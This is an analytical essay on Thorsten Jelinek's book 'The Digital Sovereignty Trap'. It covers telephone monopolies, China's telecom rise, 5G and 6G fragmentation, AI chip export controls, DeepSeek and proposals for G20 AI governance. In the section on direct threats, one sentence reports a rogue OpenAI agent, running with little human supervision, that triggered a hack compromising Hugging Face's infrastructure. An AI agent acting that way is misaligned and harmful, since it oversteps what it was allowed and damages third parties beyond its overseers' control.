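# Thorsten Jelinek's "The Digital Sovereignty Trap" and the fragmentation of technology governance

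## The book and the telephone monopolies it takes as its model

*The Digital Sovereignty Trap* is an 86-page book by the sociologist Thorsten Jelinek about governments' efforts to bring digital technology under national control. Springer published it in January 2023, in a series of short works on international relations, with the subtitle *Avoiding the Return of Silos and a Divided World*. According to the publisher's summary, Jelinek argues that governments are regulating the whole digital economy in a way that resembles the age of the telephone monopolies, while China's rise threatens the technological dominance of the United States. He also argues that governments have to contain the harms of digitalisation without closing their markets to one another, because the risks of artificial intelligence require global governance, which is in crisis.

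Jelinek took his doctorate in sociology at the University of Cambridge and later became an associate director at the World Economic Forum. A speaker biography from 2022, ITU's *Dr. Thorsten Jelinek*, lists him as Europe director of the Taihe Institute, a Beijing think tank founded in 2013, with research centres in the United States and Germany. He is also a research fellow at the Hertie School, a public policy university in Berlin, and a visiting professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A newer biography, Group on Earth Observations' *Thorsten Jelinek*, no longer mentions Taihe. It lists Siemens, Huawei and ZTE among his earlier employers, and all three companies appear in his history of telecommunications.

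Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to decide for itself how to build, use and regulate digital technology, data and networks within its borders. The geographer Georg Glasze, interviewed in FAU's *Digital sovereignty* (2025), called it a buzzword that people understand differently, but whose core is the capacity to make one's own choices about digital technology. Jelinek, in *From Past to Future*, a post for the Hertie School's blog that draws on the book, traces the idea to the principle of self-determination in the United Nations Charter. He adds that a country that wants to choose its own technology needs expertise, standards and a strong domestic industry as well as laws. This creates a risk of silos, because a government that is building up an industry has a reason to shield it. In the book, a technology silo is a national or regional market that its own suppliers, standards and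 rules close off from others, which is much broader than a store of data that nobody else can use.

The first two of the book's six chapters recount, in only eighteen pages, the rise and fall of the telephone monopolies and China's escape from dependence on Western suppliers. Chapter three covers today's silos and the disputes over 5G and 6G mobile networks. Chapter four covers AI, its governance and its possible use in cutting carbon emissions. Chapter five, "Race to the Bottom", is about the rivalry between China and the West, and chapter six contains recommendations for policymakers.

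### How the monopolies worked

For most of the twentieth century, households in industrialised countries could get a telephone from only one supplier. In most places this was a state agency, known as a PTT, that also ran the post and the telegraph. The economic justification, as Fransman (2001) explains in *Evolution of the Telecommunications Industry into the Internet Age*, was the conventional wisdom that telephony was a natural monopoly, in which returns rise with scale and one network can therefore serve a country more cheaply than two. Finland was a notable exception. Jelinek adds that the arrangement was also politically convenient, because a ministry could carry out its policies more simply through one agency than through several.

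Because the operators had no competitors, there was no market price, and officials set the tariffs. Long-distance calls earned large profits, which the operators used to keep local calls cheap. Noam (1995), in *Beyond Telecommunications Liberalization*, describes a related transfer in the United States, where payments from business users held down household bills. The arrangement also gave operators a respectable argument against competition, because a newcomer who took only the profitable traffic would have drained the profits that subsidized everybody's local calls.

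In equipment, the next layer, each large country had one favoured maker or a few. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, owned its supplier, Western Electric. Japan's operator bought from four firms (NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi and Oki), Germany's mainly from Siemens, and France's eventually from Alcatel. Every national network had its own designs, so an exchange switch built for Japan needed costly modification before it would work in Europe or America. These separate national systems were the original silos. The favoured makers had a safe market at home and grew by exporting to countries that had no maker of their own.

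Jelinek's last element is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, which began in 1865 as a telegraph union. By his account, it backed the monopoly structure until the 1980s. It dealt only with technical questions, radio frequencies and the links between national networks, and did not interfere with the closed markets.

Poor countries found it hard to break into this system. Their operators earned little from local calls and carried few of the profitable long-distance calls that could have financed an industry. They bought foreign equipment they had no part in designing. According to Jelinek, the ITU neither helped these countries bargain together nor arranged for the transfer of technology, and rich countries set aside too little money for the purpose. Fransman's history supports the general picture, since most developing countries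 and most of the smaller industrialised ones bought from a handful of specialist suppliers. Sweden was an exception because Ericsson grew up there, so a small home market made it harder to build an industry but not impossible.

Jelinek goes further and calls the result one of the most influential cartels in history, a judgement of his own that Fransman's evidence only partly supports. The equipment makers competed vigorously for orders in countries without a protected supplier, whereas members of a cartel ordinarily agree on prices or share out customers. Fransman also attributes the closed markets mostly to domestic causes, namely the belief in natural monopoly and long-standing ties between operators and their suppliers. It is easier to defend the milder claim that the operators each kept to their own territory and that the ITU coordinated the connections between them without disturbing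 the arrangement. Jelinek also dates the system too early. He has it running for 120 years from 1865, but Alexander Graham Bell did not introduce a workable telephone until 1876.

Closed markets did not prevent invention either. Fransman judges that the old system of innovation worked "remarkably well". The transistor, the laser, the design of cellular networks and the programming language C all came from AT&T's Bell Laboratories. Voters wanted better service, and national operators raced one another to introduce the next generation of switches, even as their engineers exchanged information at international conferences. But the system was bad at admitting outsiders. Only the operator and its chosen suppliers could work on the network, and new equipment moved slowly from laboratory to prototype to trial. When Vinton Cerf and his colleagues were developing packet switching, the internet's method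 of sending data in small separate bundles, AT&T's people thought they were "beside [themselves]", as Cerf recalled. The title of Jelinek's third chapter couples today's silos with "the End of Global Innovation". The history of the telephone monopolies supports a more modest fear, that silos limit who can innovate and which ideas are considered.

### How the markets opened

The United States moved first, though it had never had a PTT and AT&T was a private company. Noam recounts that after Bell's basic patents expired in the 1890s, many rivals entered the market, 508 in 1900 alone, and that AT&T prevailed by controlling interconnection, the terms on which other networks and devices could link to its own. By 1934 it owned 80 percent of American telephones. Regulators then gradually reduced its control. Decisions in 1956 and 1968 let customers attach equipment from other makers, and a court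 ruling in 1969 allowed a small microwave company, MCI, to sell private lines. In 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T for suppressing competitors. The decisive result came in 1982, when a settlement required AT&T to hand its local networks, about two-thirds of its assets, to seven regional companies, though Jelinek treats the 1974 suit as the culmination of American deregulation.

Britain and Japan cautiously ended their monopolies in the mid-1980s. Britain sold British Telecom and allowed it only one competitor, Mercury. Japan licensed three long-distance rivals to the national operator, NTT, and kept about two-thirds of NTT in state hands. France and Germany followed a decade later, and by 1998 a directive had opened telecommunications across the European Union to full competition.

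Jelinek stresses that politics drove this change, as the US government used its advantages to open markets for American firms. In the other two histories, Noam and Fransman give more weight to customers and equipment. Noam attributes the change mainly to the growth of service industries, whose firms depended on communications and disliked paying to subsidise households. Fransman points to the equipment makers, who had learned so much by the 1980s that a new operator could buy a complete network from them ready-made. In 1999 the equipment maker Cisco spent 18.7 percent of its sales on research and development, compared with 1.9 percent at British Telecom and practically nothing at WorldCom, an aggressive newcomer. If Noam and Fransman are right, the old silos broke up partly because they no longer suited powerful users, and the right political ideas would not have been enough to break them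 up.

Noam also distinguishes liberalisation, which lets competitors in, from deregulation, which removes rules. This somewhat complicates Jelinek's sequence of regulated monopoly, deregulation and now a "grand re-regulation". Britain and the United States wrote more rules after opening their markets, at least at first, because somebody had to decide what a newcomer should pay to connect to the incumbent's wires. More regulation today therefore doesn't by itself show that markets are closing.

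Shared standards replaced national designs. Engineers and companies agreed on internet protocols in the Internet Engineering Task Force and on mobile standards in bodies such as 3GPP, and a new organisation, ICANN, came to oversee the internet's system of names and addresses. In this approach, called multistakeholder governance, governments, companies, engineers and civil society make the rules together. Jelinek values it, but he describes ICANN in its early years as a soft extension of American hegemony. ICANN's contract with the US government ended only in 2016.

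### The Plaza Accord

Jelinek uses Japan as an example of how hard the United States could push. He writes that the United States used the threat of trade sanctions to open Japan's telecommunications market, and that the Plaza Accord of 1985 pushed Japan into stagnation. In that agreement, the finance ministers and central bankers of five large economies agreed to lower the dollar's value.

Ito (2015), in *The Plaza Agreement and Japan*, records that in talks that began in 1985, Washington demanded that Japan open several sectors, including telecommunications. Fransman reports that NTT started to buy from outside its circle of suppliers partly because of American trade pressure.

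The claim about stagnation is much weaker. Japan was more than willing to join the Plaza Accord. Its finance minister, Noboru Takeshita, proposed stronger wording than the others would accept, probably in part to ease the trade disputes. The yen then rose from about 240 to the dollar to 155 within a year. Yet the Japanese economy grew by around 5 percent a year in the second half of the 1980s, and growth fell to between 1 and 2 percent only after 1992. VoxEU's *What should the US and China learn from the past US-Japan conflict?* blames the Bank of Japan's response. To slow the yen's rise, the bank held its discount rate at 2.5 percent, then a record low, from February 1987 to May 1989. Low rates inflated share and land prices, and the long slump came from the collapse of that bubble and a series of policy errors. Pettis (2010) likewise faults Japan for adjusting too late and then responding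 to the strong yen with low interest rates and a surge of investment.

Jelinek's view has some support. A commentary in The Japan Times (2024) called the accord a crucial factor in the stagnation, and *Time of Troubles*, a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, identifies two recessions that a strong yen caused, in the late 1980s and the early 1990s. Still, the evidence supports at most an indirect link, through decisions that Japan's own authorities could have made differently.

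### China's way in

China is the latecomer that succeeded. Jelinek begins in 1978, when the country had fewer than two million telephones and its leaders made telecommunications a priority of their economic reforms. A state research programme trained a new generation of engineers from the early 1980s. At the same time, China cut import tariffs and bought Western equipment with development-bank loans, on terms that required the sellers to form joint ventures, build factories in China and transfer technology to state-owned firms. Siemens and Alcatel were among the first to accept. The third part of the strategy was domestic competition. Four Chinese companies, of which only Huawei was private, competed with one another as well as with foreign firms. ZTE, Julong and Huawei emerged in the 1980s, and Datang followed in 1998.

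In 1990 China still had less than one telephone for every hundred people, but Jelinek says it had overtaken the West by the time mobile networks moved from the third to the fourth generation. He acknowledges the accusations that Chinese manufacturers copied Western technology, but holds that the three-part strategy explains more of their rise.

*China and Africa*, a study of telecommunications policy, finds that Chinese manufacturers also benefited from the liberalised markets that African countries had adopted on the Western model, and that China did not export its own system of competing state operators. This supports Jelinek's case against silos, since Huawei and ZTE needed open markets abroad. But he also writes that a poor country often needs a phase of protection before its industry can compete, and China used its own market as leverage by placing conditions on foreign sellers. The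 history therefore does not show that every barrier is a mistake. Governments still face the awkward question of how to tell a temporary barrier from the beginning of a silo, and the Chinese case offers only a partial answer, which is to keep importing and make domestic firms compete.

### Where the comparison with today is weak

Jelinek acknowledges one difference between the two periods. Governments once intervened to promote growth and development, whereas rivalry and national security drive most of today's measures, including export controls and equipment bans.

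Ownership and reach matter at least as much. A PTT belonged to the state whose territory it served, and ministers could set its prices, choose its suppliers and eventually expose it to competition. AT&T was private, but American courts could break it up. The largest digital companies are both private and global. In Green European Journal's *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), the researcher Cecilia Rikap discusses Google, Amazon and Microsoft as the centres of corporate power in an economy that is moving to the cloud, where customers rent computing from remote data centres. Most governments that rely on these three companies neither own them nor have the power to break them up. As an example of such reliance, Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* describes how airports froze and a stock market shut after drones struck Amazon data centres in West Asia in March 2026.

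The remedy of the 1980s does not carry over neatly. A European government could open its telephone market by abolishing a legal monopoly it had created, but Amazon has no such monopoly to abolish. Governments that protected a PTT were keeping competitors out, while a government that pays for a domestic cloud provider may be adding one. A country that rents its computing from a few foreign firms is better compared to one that bought its telephone exchanges from a few foreign makers, and Jelinek's pages on latecomers describe that position well.

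The telephone silos also never cut off calls between countries. The national networks were connected, and the ITU's work included overseeing the connections. Only the business of building and running the networks stayed closed. This history shows that an industry can be divided while its network stays whole, but not whether today's divisions will also leave the network whole.

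## How the pursuit of digital sovereignty is said to divide technology

Jelinek does not object to digital sovereignty as such. In an opinion article, Pandaily's *Beware the Digital Sovereignty Trap*, he calls it reasonable for governments to want control over their citizens' data and a free choice of technology for critical networks. The trap, as he defines it there, is that politics can turn this demand into protectionism, which then damages the worldwide system of research and trade that produces new technology. His argument amounts to a causal chain:

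1. A government fears dependence on foreign technology.
2. It restricts foreign suppliers and pays for domestic ones.
3. Rival states answer in kind.
4. Research programmes, standards and supply chains separate.
5. Innovation slows, and poorer countries lose access to technology or have to choose a side.

In the article and his post for the Hertie School, Jelinek supports the early steps of his argument with examples: American sanctions on Huawei, bans on Chinese 5G equipment, limits on chips, and China's redoubled effort to become self-reliant. His main evidence that research is separating is that the United States, the European Union and China each run their own state-backed 6G programmes. He largely assumes that separate funding will produce separate technology and that innovation will suffer. He does not measure a loss of innovation or examine the harm to a particular poor country in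 either text.

In the opinion article, Jelinek also dates the turn away from openness to May 2019, when the United States imposed its sanctions on Huawei. But Ahokangas, Gisca and colleagues (2023) point out in *Toward an integrated framework for developing European 6G innovation* that European research programmes long admitted Chinese companies, while China kept its own 5G and 6G programmes closed to foreign ones. Openness was already uneven before the sanctions, so it is hard to treat them as the start of the turn.

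### What each power says it is protecting

In the Hertie post, Jelinek describes American policy since Donald Trump's first term as an effort to contain China and keep technological leadership, with methods reminiscent of the monopoly era. The US government justifies its policy on national security grounds. *How NTIA “Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security” might influence*, an analysis on the blog of the engineers' society IEEE ComSoc, cites a presidential memorandum of December 2025, "Winning the 6G Race", which treats 6G as a foundation of security, foreign policy and prosperity. Supporters of chip controls make a more specifically military argument. Triolo's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* summarises their view that advanced computing could shape future military balances, which makes limits prudent even at a clear economic cost.

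The European Union worries about dependence. Jelinek quotes Thierry Breton, then an EU commissioner, on dependencies "that could be weaponised against us". The EU has relied mainly on privacy and cybersecurity rules, which Washington regards as protectionism against American companies. Europeans now worry about American suppliers as well as Chinese ones. Teevan, Pearson and Muscat (2026), in *Sovereignty in European international digital policy*, recall Elon Musk's threats in 2022 to withdraw the Starlink satellite service from Ukraine, which made the EU's plan for its own satellite network more urgent.

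Europe has arguably avoided the trap. In *‘Having Your (Digital) Cake and Eating It’*, Lucenti, Bonnamy and colleagues (2026) examined 64 speeches, strategies and other official texts, mostly from 2019 to 2024. They conclude that the EU came to reconcile sovereignty with openness by seeking more selective foreign ties instead of self-sufficiency. Their evidence shows that European leaders developed a coherent position, but not whether European markets stayed open.

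China speaks of cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state may control the internet on its own territory. Teevan and colleagues note that laws of 2017 and 2021 extended the Chinese state's reach over data that Chinese firms hold. The economic counterpart is self-reliance. According to *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report by the Berlin-based China research institute MERICS, Beijing considers AI strategic for national and economic security and wants it to be "independent and controllable". Semiconductors are the most heavily subsidised part of this effort. But an earlier MERICS study, *China's AI development model*, found that the authorities were planning for self-reliance while maintaining links with foreign research wherever these were useful.

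Jelinek traces the division of technology to a fear of dependence, which describes Europe and China better than the United States. The United States restricts technology largely to keep its lead, so it could continue to do so even if it depended on no other country.

### 5G equipment and the case for restrictions

According to Jelinek, those who have fallen into the trap see the mobile industry as a crucial point of conflict. The United States banned Chinese 5G equipment and pressed its allies to follow. The EU responded in 2020 with the 5G Toolbox, a set of measures for reducing security risks that each member state was to implement. Teevan and colleagues report that by 2025 the European Commission counted only ten states that had fully implemented it. They also cite the firm Strand Consult's estimates of the share of 5G radio equipment that countries buy from China: 59 percent in Germany,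 around 30 percent in Italy, Spain and Finland, 13 percent in France, 3 percent in Sweden and none in the Baltic states.

Europe has since become stricter. Germany decided in 2024 to phase out some Huawei and ZTE equipment, and in late 2025 it authorized its interior ministry to order the removal of insecure components. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said Germany will keep Chinese suppliers out of its 6G network. A proposed EU law would exclude "high-risk" vendors from networks across the union.

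The security case for such measures is stronger than Jelinek's articles suggest. A maker of network equipment usually supplies software updates and repairs for years after the sale, so an inspection on delivery cannot rule out a harmful change later. Chinese law also gives the state power over Chinese companies. NTIA's *Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security* (2026), a declaration by the United States and 24 other governments, states that one country's choice affects others because networks are connected across borders. GCOT, a coalition of governments concerned with telecommunications, has published security principles for 6G that ask for protections from the outset because mobile networks are so central to national infrastructure.

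One of the book's section headings contrasts an "Outright Ban of 5G" with "Raising Security Standards in Europe". Common security standards are easier to reconcile with an open market, since any company can try to meet them. But testing a product cannot establish whether a government will one day pressure its maker. Still, Jelinek has grounds for suspicion about bans. The declaration lists economic competitiveness, security and global leadership as benefits of 6G, and when governments pursue all three at once, it is hard to tell which one a ban serves.

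### Has 6G split?

In the opinion article, Jelinek says that 5G came out of a global innovation system, but that the research leading to 6G does not. The book's section on 6G is called "Hard Decoupling of 6G Innovation". In an early forecast, MERICS similarly saw a risk that 6G would not be a worldwide standard, because the United States and a growing number of governments wanted to avoid a repeat of 5G, which had brought Huawei and ZTE a large share of the global market.

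6G research is separating mainly into a Chinese camp and one made up of the United States and its partners, rather than neatly into three. The EU's 6G research partnership does have the explicit mission of fostering European technological sovereignty, and *China launches 6G pilot program as field trials accelerate* (Tomás, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry started a programme in June 2026 to prepare for commercial 6G. But Ahokangas and colleagues describe joint work between the European partnership and American programmes. The European industry association 6G-IA (2025) reports that in October 2025 it issued a joint declaration with research alliances from countries including India, the United States, Brazil and Britain. No Chinese body was among them. India initially stayed out of the American-led declaration but endorsed it in September 2026, according to *India backs global call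 to action on 6G leadership, security* (IANS, 2026).

The technical standard is still unified, and engineers write it together in 3GPP, a partnership of seven regional standards organisations. Companies submit proposals, working groups study them, and plenary meetings approve the resulting specifications. The regional organisations then publish these as standards, and the ITU evaluates the radio technology for international approval.

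Three of 3GPP's working groups met in the Chinese city of Dalian in May 2026, according to the research firm Ofinno. More than 590 delegates attended the plenary in Singapore the next month. IEEE ComSoc's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21 which will specify 6G RAN, Core* (2026) reports that they approved a single timetable for the first 6G specifications, with the last technical details due in March 2029.

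Much of 6G's basic design is already settled. Ericsson's *6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions* lists an agreed waveform (the form of the radio signal), channel widths of up to 400 megahertz, and error-correcting codes that come largely from 5G. Montojo's *Building the 6G standard* (2026) likewise describes 5G technology as the foundation of 6G's radio link. To that extent, 6G builds on the shared research that Jelinek admires. Operators and manufacturers were still arguing in June about how networks should move from 5G to 6G, but that dispute is over business and engineering, not between geopolitical blocs.

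Financial interests help keep the mobile standard unified. In Fierce Network's *Qualcomm keeps China in its 6G sights*, executives of the American chip designer Qualcomm called global roaming a powerful incentive, and its head of licensing had heard no sign that China wanted its own standard. Qualcomm has a stake in the matter because it earns money from patents on mobile technology and would suffer from a split. But Chinese companies have a similar interest. MLex (2026), in an analysis of 5G patents, found that Huawei was dominant in the size of its portfolio and its participation in standards work. Schindler (2024), in *6G split talk underlines risky work of standards-setting*, notes that a Chinese vice minister publicly called for a unified global 6G standard in November 2024.

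Government policy also helped the common 5G standard survive. South China Morning Post's *5G global standards won’t split despite scrutiny of Chinese telecoms gear makers* credits Washington's 2020 decision to change a rule that had stopped American companies from working with Chinese ones on global standards. The change exempted this work from US restrictions, but a later administration could withdraw the exemption.

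The declaration of July 2026 does not do this. It mentions joint work on global standards, within the existing organisations, only as one of several further steps governments might explore, and leaves each government free to take its own position there. According to the IEEE ComSoc analysis, the initiative cannot override 3GPP or the ITU, although it could politicise their work. The allocation of radio frequencies may pose a more immediate danger. Tomás (2026) reports in *6G standards face fragmentation risk amid spectrum and AI disputes, Téral says* that the research firm Téral warned in October 2026 of fragmentation over spectrum and network architecture. Governments will negotiate over frequencies at an ITU conference in Shanghai in late 2027.

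So far, Jelinek has been largely right about research funding and the equipment market, but wrong about the standard. The result partly resembles the closed equipment markets of the telephone era, except that Chinese and Western manufacturers are now preparing to build to the same specifications. Allied governments may find this useful because, as Keith (2026) notes in *Commerce Official Dabbar Says Allies Must Coordinate on 6G Equipment*, shared standards could help American and allied vendors gain scale and compete abroad.

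### AI chips and DeepSeek

In *AI reshapes race for digital sovereignty* (2025), Jelinek extends his argument to AI. He treats computing power and mobile networks as parts of one infrastructure and says the shift to AI will require far more capital than the first internet revolution did. If so, few countries could afford a complete system of their own.

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. It later tightened the rules, then relaxed some of them under President Trump. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), reports in October 2024 revealed that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made at least hundreds of thousands of restricted chip dies (the circuits inside AI chips) for Huawei, and the United States responded to this breach in January 2025 by adding a rule on due diligence by chip factories. This sequence fits the middle of Jelinek's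 chain, in which one side restricts, the other adapts, and the first restricts again.

It is less clear whether the controls slow China down. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, apparently at a much lower cost. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests that the controls may be accelerating Chinese progress, because engineers had to find more efficient ways to use the computing power they had. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* goes further and describes a parallel Chinese system of innovation, though it accepts that the controls gave the United States time.

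DeepSeek is weak evidence for the idea that restrictions cause innovation. The company relied on American chips from Nvidia. RAND argues that earlier and better controls would have left it with Nvidia's H20, while Western companies could buy the H100, which has 6.7 times the computational performance. The controls also may not have inspired DeepSeek's methods. In testimony to Congress, Allen traced some of them to High-Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, which had long worked on making computation faster and cheaper. Allen saw some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain China's AI sector, but rejected the conclusion that advanced AI does not need huge numbers of chips. Companies with more chips also benefit from more efficient methods.

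*Dynamic Precision Export Control*, an opinion essay in The National Interest, attributes the delay of DeepSeek's next model to American export rules, a shortage of chips, and Beijing's pressure on leading companies to use Huawei's Ascend processors. If that account is correct, China's own pursuit of sovereignty helped slow one of its best laboratories, which is the kind of damage Jelinek warns about.

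The controls seem to have limited how much computing power Chinese companies had, while giving them and their government stronger reasons to use it more efficiently and to build substitutes. How these effects compare will depend on how quickly the substitutes improve. In February 2025 RAND considered Huawei's chips uncompetitive because the Ascend 910B was only 1.2 times better than its predecessor, while industry leaders were tripling performance with each generation. That same month Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that a network of more than 2,000 companies was working to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* took the prediction seriously and concluded that controls could slow and disrupt the Chinese effort but not stop it.

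Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* challenges the link between restriction and retaliation. It argues that Beijing will support its own chip industry whatever Washington does now, because it knows that the United States could cut off supplies at any time. On this view, strict controls add little to China's determination and hamper Chinese AI in the meantime. This is a good argument for keeping existing controls, but it is less persuasive as a defence of having introduced them, since past restrictions are one reason why Beijing expects more.

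### Estimates of the cost

Economists have tried to measure the losses that Jelinek mostly assumes. In *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, Góes and Bekkers (2022) built a model of the world economy in which countries learn from the goods they import. They divided the world into an eastern and a western bloc according to countries' foreign policies, then raised the cost of trade between the two. Welfare fell by as much as 12 percent in some regions. The losses were largest in poorer regions, which had less access to the technology of richer ones, and were much smaller when the economists removed the spread of ideas from the model. At the International Monetary Fund, Cerdeiro and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* that technological fragmentation could reduce output by around 5 percent in many economies.

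These results support Jelinek's claim that poorer countries have the most to lose. But they describe a much deeper division than the current one, in which chip controls are partial and there is a common mobile standard. The larger estimate also depends on how much countries learn through trade, and engineers can also learn from published research and freely available models. Neither estimate includes the value of any security that restrictions might provide, so neither can show whether a particular restriction is worthwhile.

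Poorer countries also have better political choices than the chain implies. In *Competition in the age of 6G* (2026), a commentary in China's state-run Beijing Review, Lan Xinzhen writes that many governments do not want to choose sides and prefer affordable equipment and flexible partnerships. Some have nevertheless joined the American-led declaration, including Albania, Honduras, Paraguay and the Philippines. The declaration raises the possibility that development finance agencies will work more closely together to help pay for "secure" networks abroad. This rivalry may bring a poor country better offers, at least while both sides are competing for its business.

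### When does protection become a trap?

The most serious difficulty for Jelinek is that, in his own account of how countries develop, protection is often necessary and helped China. He therefore needs a way to distinguish useful protection from the trap. In the opinion article, he says only that sovereignty goes wrong when it becomes politicized, which does not help much because every decision to protect an industry is political.

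The best reply Jelinek could make is that China's protection worked under particular conditions. These suggest judging a measure by whether it helps domestic firms learn, whether it exposes them to competition, and whether the government will remove it once they have caught up. A European research programme that admits foreign partners would do well. A permanent rule that reserves public contracts for one local supplier would do badly, as would China's closed 6G programmes, now that Chinese companies are among the leaders.

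Security bans are not meant to build an industry, so the test does not suit them. It is fairer to ask whether the danger is specific and whether a narrower measure would deal with it. For example, removing a supplier from the core of a military network is easier to defend than excluding it from every market.

Chip controls fit neither pattern well. They protect a young industry in China rather than in the United States, because Huawei faces less competition at home when Nvidia cannot sell its best products there. Beijing appears to understand this advantage, since it had not yet approved imports of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, when Perry World House published its analysis.

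## What the book says about AI and how countries should cooperate

AI is Jelinek's strongest reason to worry about a divided world. Countries that closed their telephone markets lost money and ideas, but they did not endanger one another. AI brings risks that cross borders, and Jelinek argues that the rivalry over it is weakening the institutions that could manage them. The risks and the rivalry make each other worse, because a government that treats AI as a matter of national security wants more control at home and trusts foreign partners less, which leaves it less prepared for dangers from abroad.

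The book's fourth chapter, "The Transformation of Our Time", covers AI and international cooperation in eighteen pages. It begins with "The Changing Nature of Cyberphysical Threats" and "The Risk of Structural Imbalances", then discusses a gap in governance and the inevitable spread of AI. Jelinek had already divided the risks into these two classes in a 2020 policy brief, *Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, written with Danil Kerimi of the World Economic Forum and the Yale ethicist Wendell Wallach. The brief is his most detailed proposal for an international institution, and it is addressed to the G20, a forum of the largest economies that has no permanent secretariat and cannot bind its members.

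### Direct threats and structural imbalances

Direct threats affect a particular system or sector. Jelinek and colleagues expected attackers to use AI to expand existing cyberattacks, target them more precisely and invent new ones. Some would be cyber-physical attacks, which use a network to damage physical infrastructure such as a power grid. Direct threats also include accidents, because AI systems can fail in unintended ways and attackers can then exploit the fault.

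By 2026, governments were concerned about both kinds of direct threat. *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (Geo News, 2026) mentions that a rogue OpenAI agent, a program running with little human supervision, triggered a hack that compromised the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

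Structural imbalances are slower harms that spread through a whole society. The brief's economic examples are mass job losses, underemployment and the loss of skills, which would especially threaten low- and middle-income countries. People could also lose privacy, dignity and a sense of meaning. AI could shift power between the state, business and society, making authoritarian governments totalitarian and eroding democratic institutions. Competition for leadership in AI could also disrupt relations between states.

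The two classes overlap. Jelinek and colleagues list autonomous weapons under structural imbalances because the spread of these weapons could lead to continual conflict, but each attack would also be a direct threat. Their claim that no single country can deal effectively with either class has a more serious weakness. It is persuasive for an attack that starts in one country and shuts down a hospital in another, but less so for problems such as unemployment, because a government can retrain workers, change its taxes or strengthen its privacy laws without other countries' agreement. Poor countries do have a case for outside help, because AI in rich countries could remove jobs they had hoped to attract.

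### Why AI is hard to govern

Jelinek and colleagues give three reasons:

1. AI is a collection of different technologies, whose risks vary by use, industry and place. Existing regulation does not match this variety and cannot keep up with the pace of change.
2. Countries and companies are competing for leadership. Competition encourages innovation, but it also weakens responsibility and concentrates resources in a few hands.
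3. Cultural differences and rival political systems produce conflicting rules, while nationalism and distrust of international institutions make the conflicts harder to settle.

Only the last two are about geopolitics. Better relations between the United States and China would not solve the whole problem, because even countries on good terms would have trouble writing rules for a technology used in both medical scanners and weapons.

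The authors also noted that by 2020 many organisations had published ethical guidelines for AI, and the G20 had adopted a set in 2019, but few had worked out how governments would cooperate to carry them out. Overlapping international institutions already set rules for digital technology with no single body in charge, an arrangement political scientists call a regime complex. The authors accepted that this arrangement has advantages, since separate bodies can notice different problems and adapt solutions to local needs. But they feared that growing demands for digital sovereignty would turn it into a collection of national systems that no longer worked together.

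### The proposed G20 committee

As a remedy, Jelinek and colleagues proposed a permanent Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence within the G20. It would bring together heads of state and government and important non-state representatives under a common charter, with co-chairs who rotate every year. It would coordinate other institutions rather than replace them. They describe four features.

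To coordinate the work, the committee would link the G20's own task forces and advisory groups with outside organisations and divide tasks among them. It could also help prepare and negotiate treaties.

*Accountable procedures.* Members would decide under open rules and have to justify their decisions. The authors wanted to leave some room for informality, which they credit with the G20's survival.

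*Foresight.* The committee would monitor AI and the policies that apply to it, issue early warnings, and look for gaps and conflicts between existing rules.

Public consultation would give civil society groups and countries outside the G20 a formal role through a separate secretariat. This matters because most countries have no seat of their own in the G20.

The committee would have no direct power of enforcement, which the authors considered neither feasible nor desirable. This makes the plan easier for governments to accept but limits what the committee could do about a member that ignored a warning. The brief is not entirely clear about the committee's intended role. The committee could help negotiate treaties but would not issue new governance instruments of its own, so presumably it would prepare agreements for governments to adopt elsewhere.

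Since even this would require consensus and money, the authors proposed starting with a lighter Coordinating Forum. Governments and other participants would join voluntarily and meet repeatedly to discuss the later committee's goals and design. The forum would not require reforming the G20.

Digital sovereignty is the first of seven themes on the proposed agenda. The committee would look for policies that balance it with multilateralism (cooperation among many states through common institutions) and a level playing field for companies worldwide. The other themes include a fair transition for workers, the needs of developing countries, offensive cyber technology and system failures. Jelinek was already treating sovereignty as something for governments to negotiate over rather than abolish two and a half years before the book appeared.

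The G20 has built a body of this kind before. After the 2008 financial crisis, its leaders turned an informal forum of financial authorities, founded in 1999, into the Financial Stability Board, which has a secretariat but cannot compel governments. The authors do not use this precedent, but it supports their idea of starting with a forum. However, governments strengthened the earlier forum only after a shared disaster, so the motivation to do the same again may be missing.

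### What Jelinek recommends elsewhere

The book's sixth chapter, "Recommendations for Policymakers", is only about six pages long and is not freely available. Jelinek's other writings can't replace it, but they show his general position. In his post for the Hertie School, he calls for a "profound overhaul" of multilateral institutions and a fair partnership between the West and Global South countries, which want digital sovereignty of their own. He warns that deals between two states or within small alliances could deepen the present crisis. In his opinion article for Pandaily, he asks political leaders to balance the interests of different regions and to work even with strategic competitors to solve problems. In 2025 he wrote in China Daily of a "Digital Westphalia" in which countries would build on their own sovereign strategies.

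These are aims more than instructions. None of the three texts explains which institution should change first, who would pay, or what the United States and China would each have to give up. That kind of detail appears in the G20 brief and in a later brief on a much smaller scale.

### Data cooperatives and interoperability

In 2023 Jelinek and fourteen others wrote *Equitable Digital Transformation* (Bühler, Calzada and colleagues, 2023), a proposal to the G20 on data cooperatives. They were concerned about small firms and communities that depend on a few large technology companies. Members of a data cooperative own it, run it democratically and share data through it while keeping control of what they contribute. One driver or farmer has little bargaining power, but several thousand together may have information that others will pay for.

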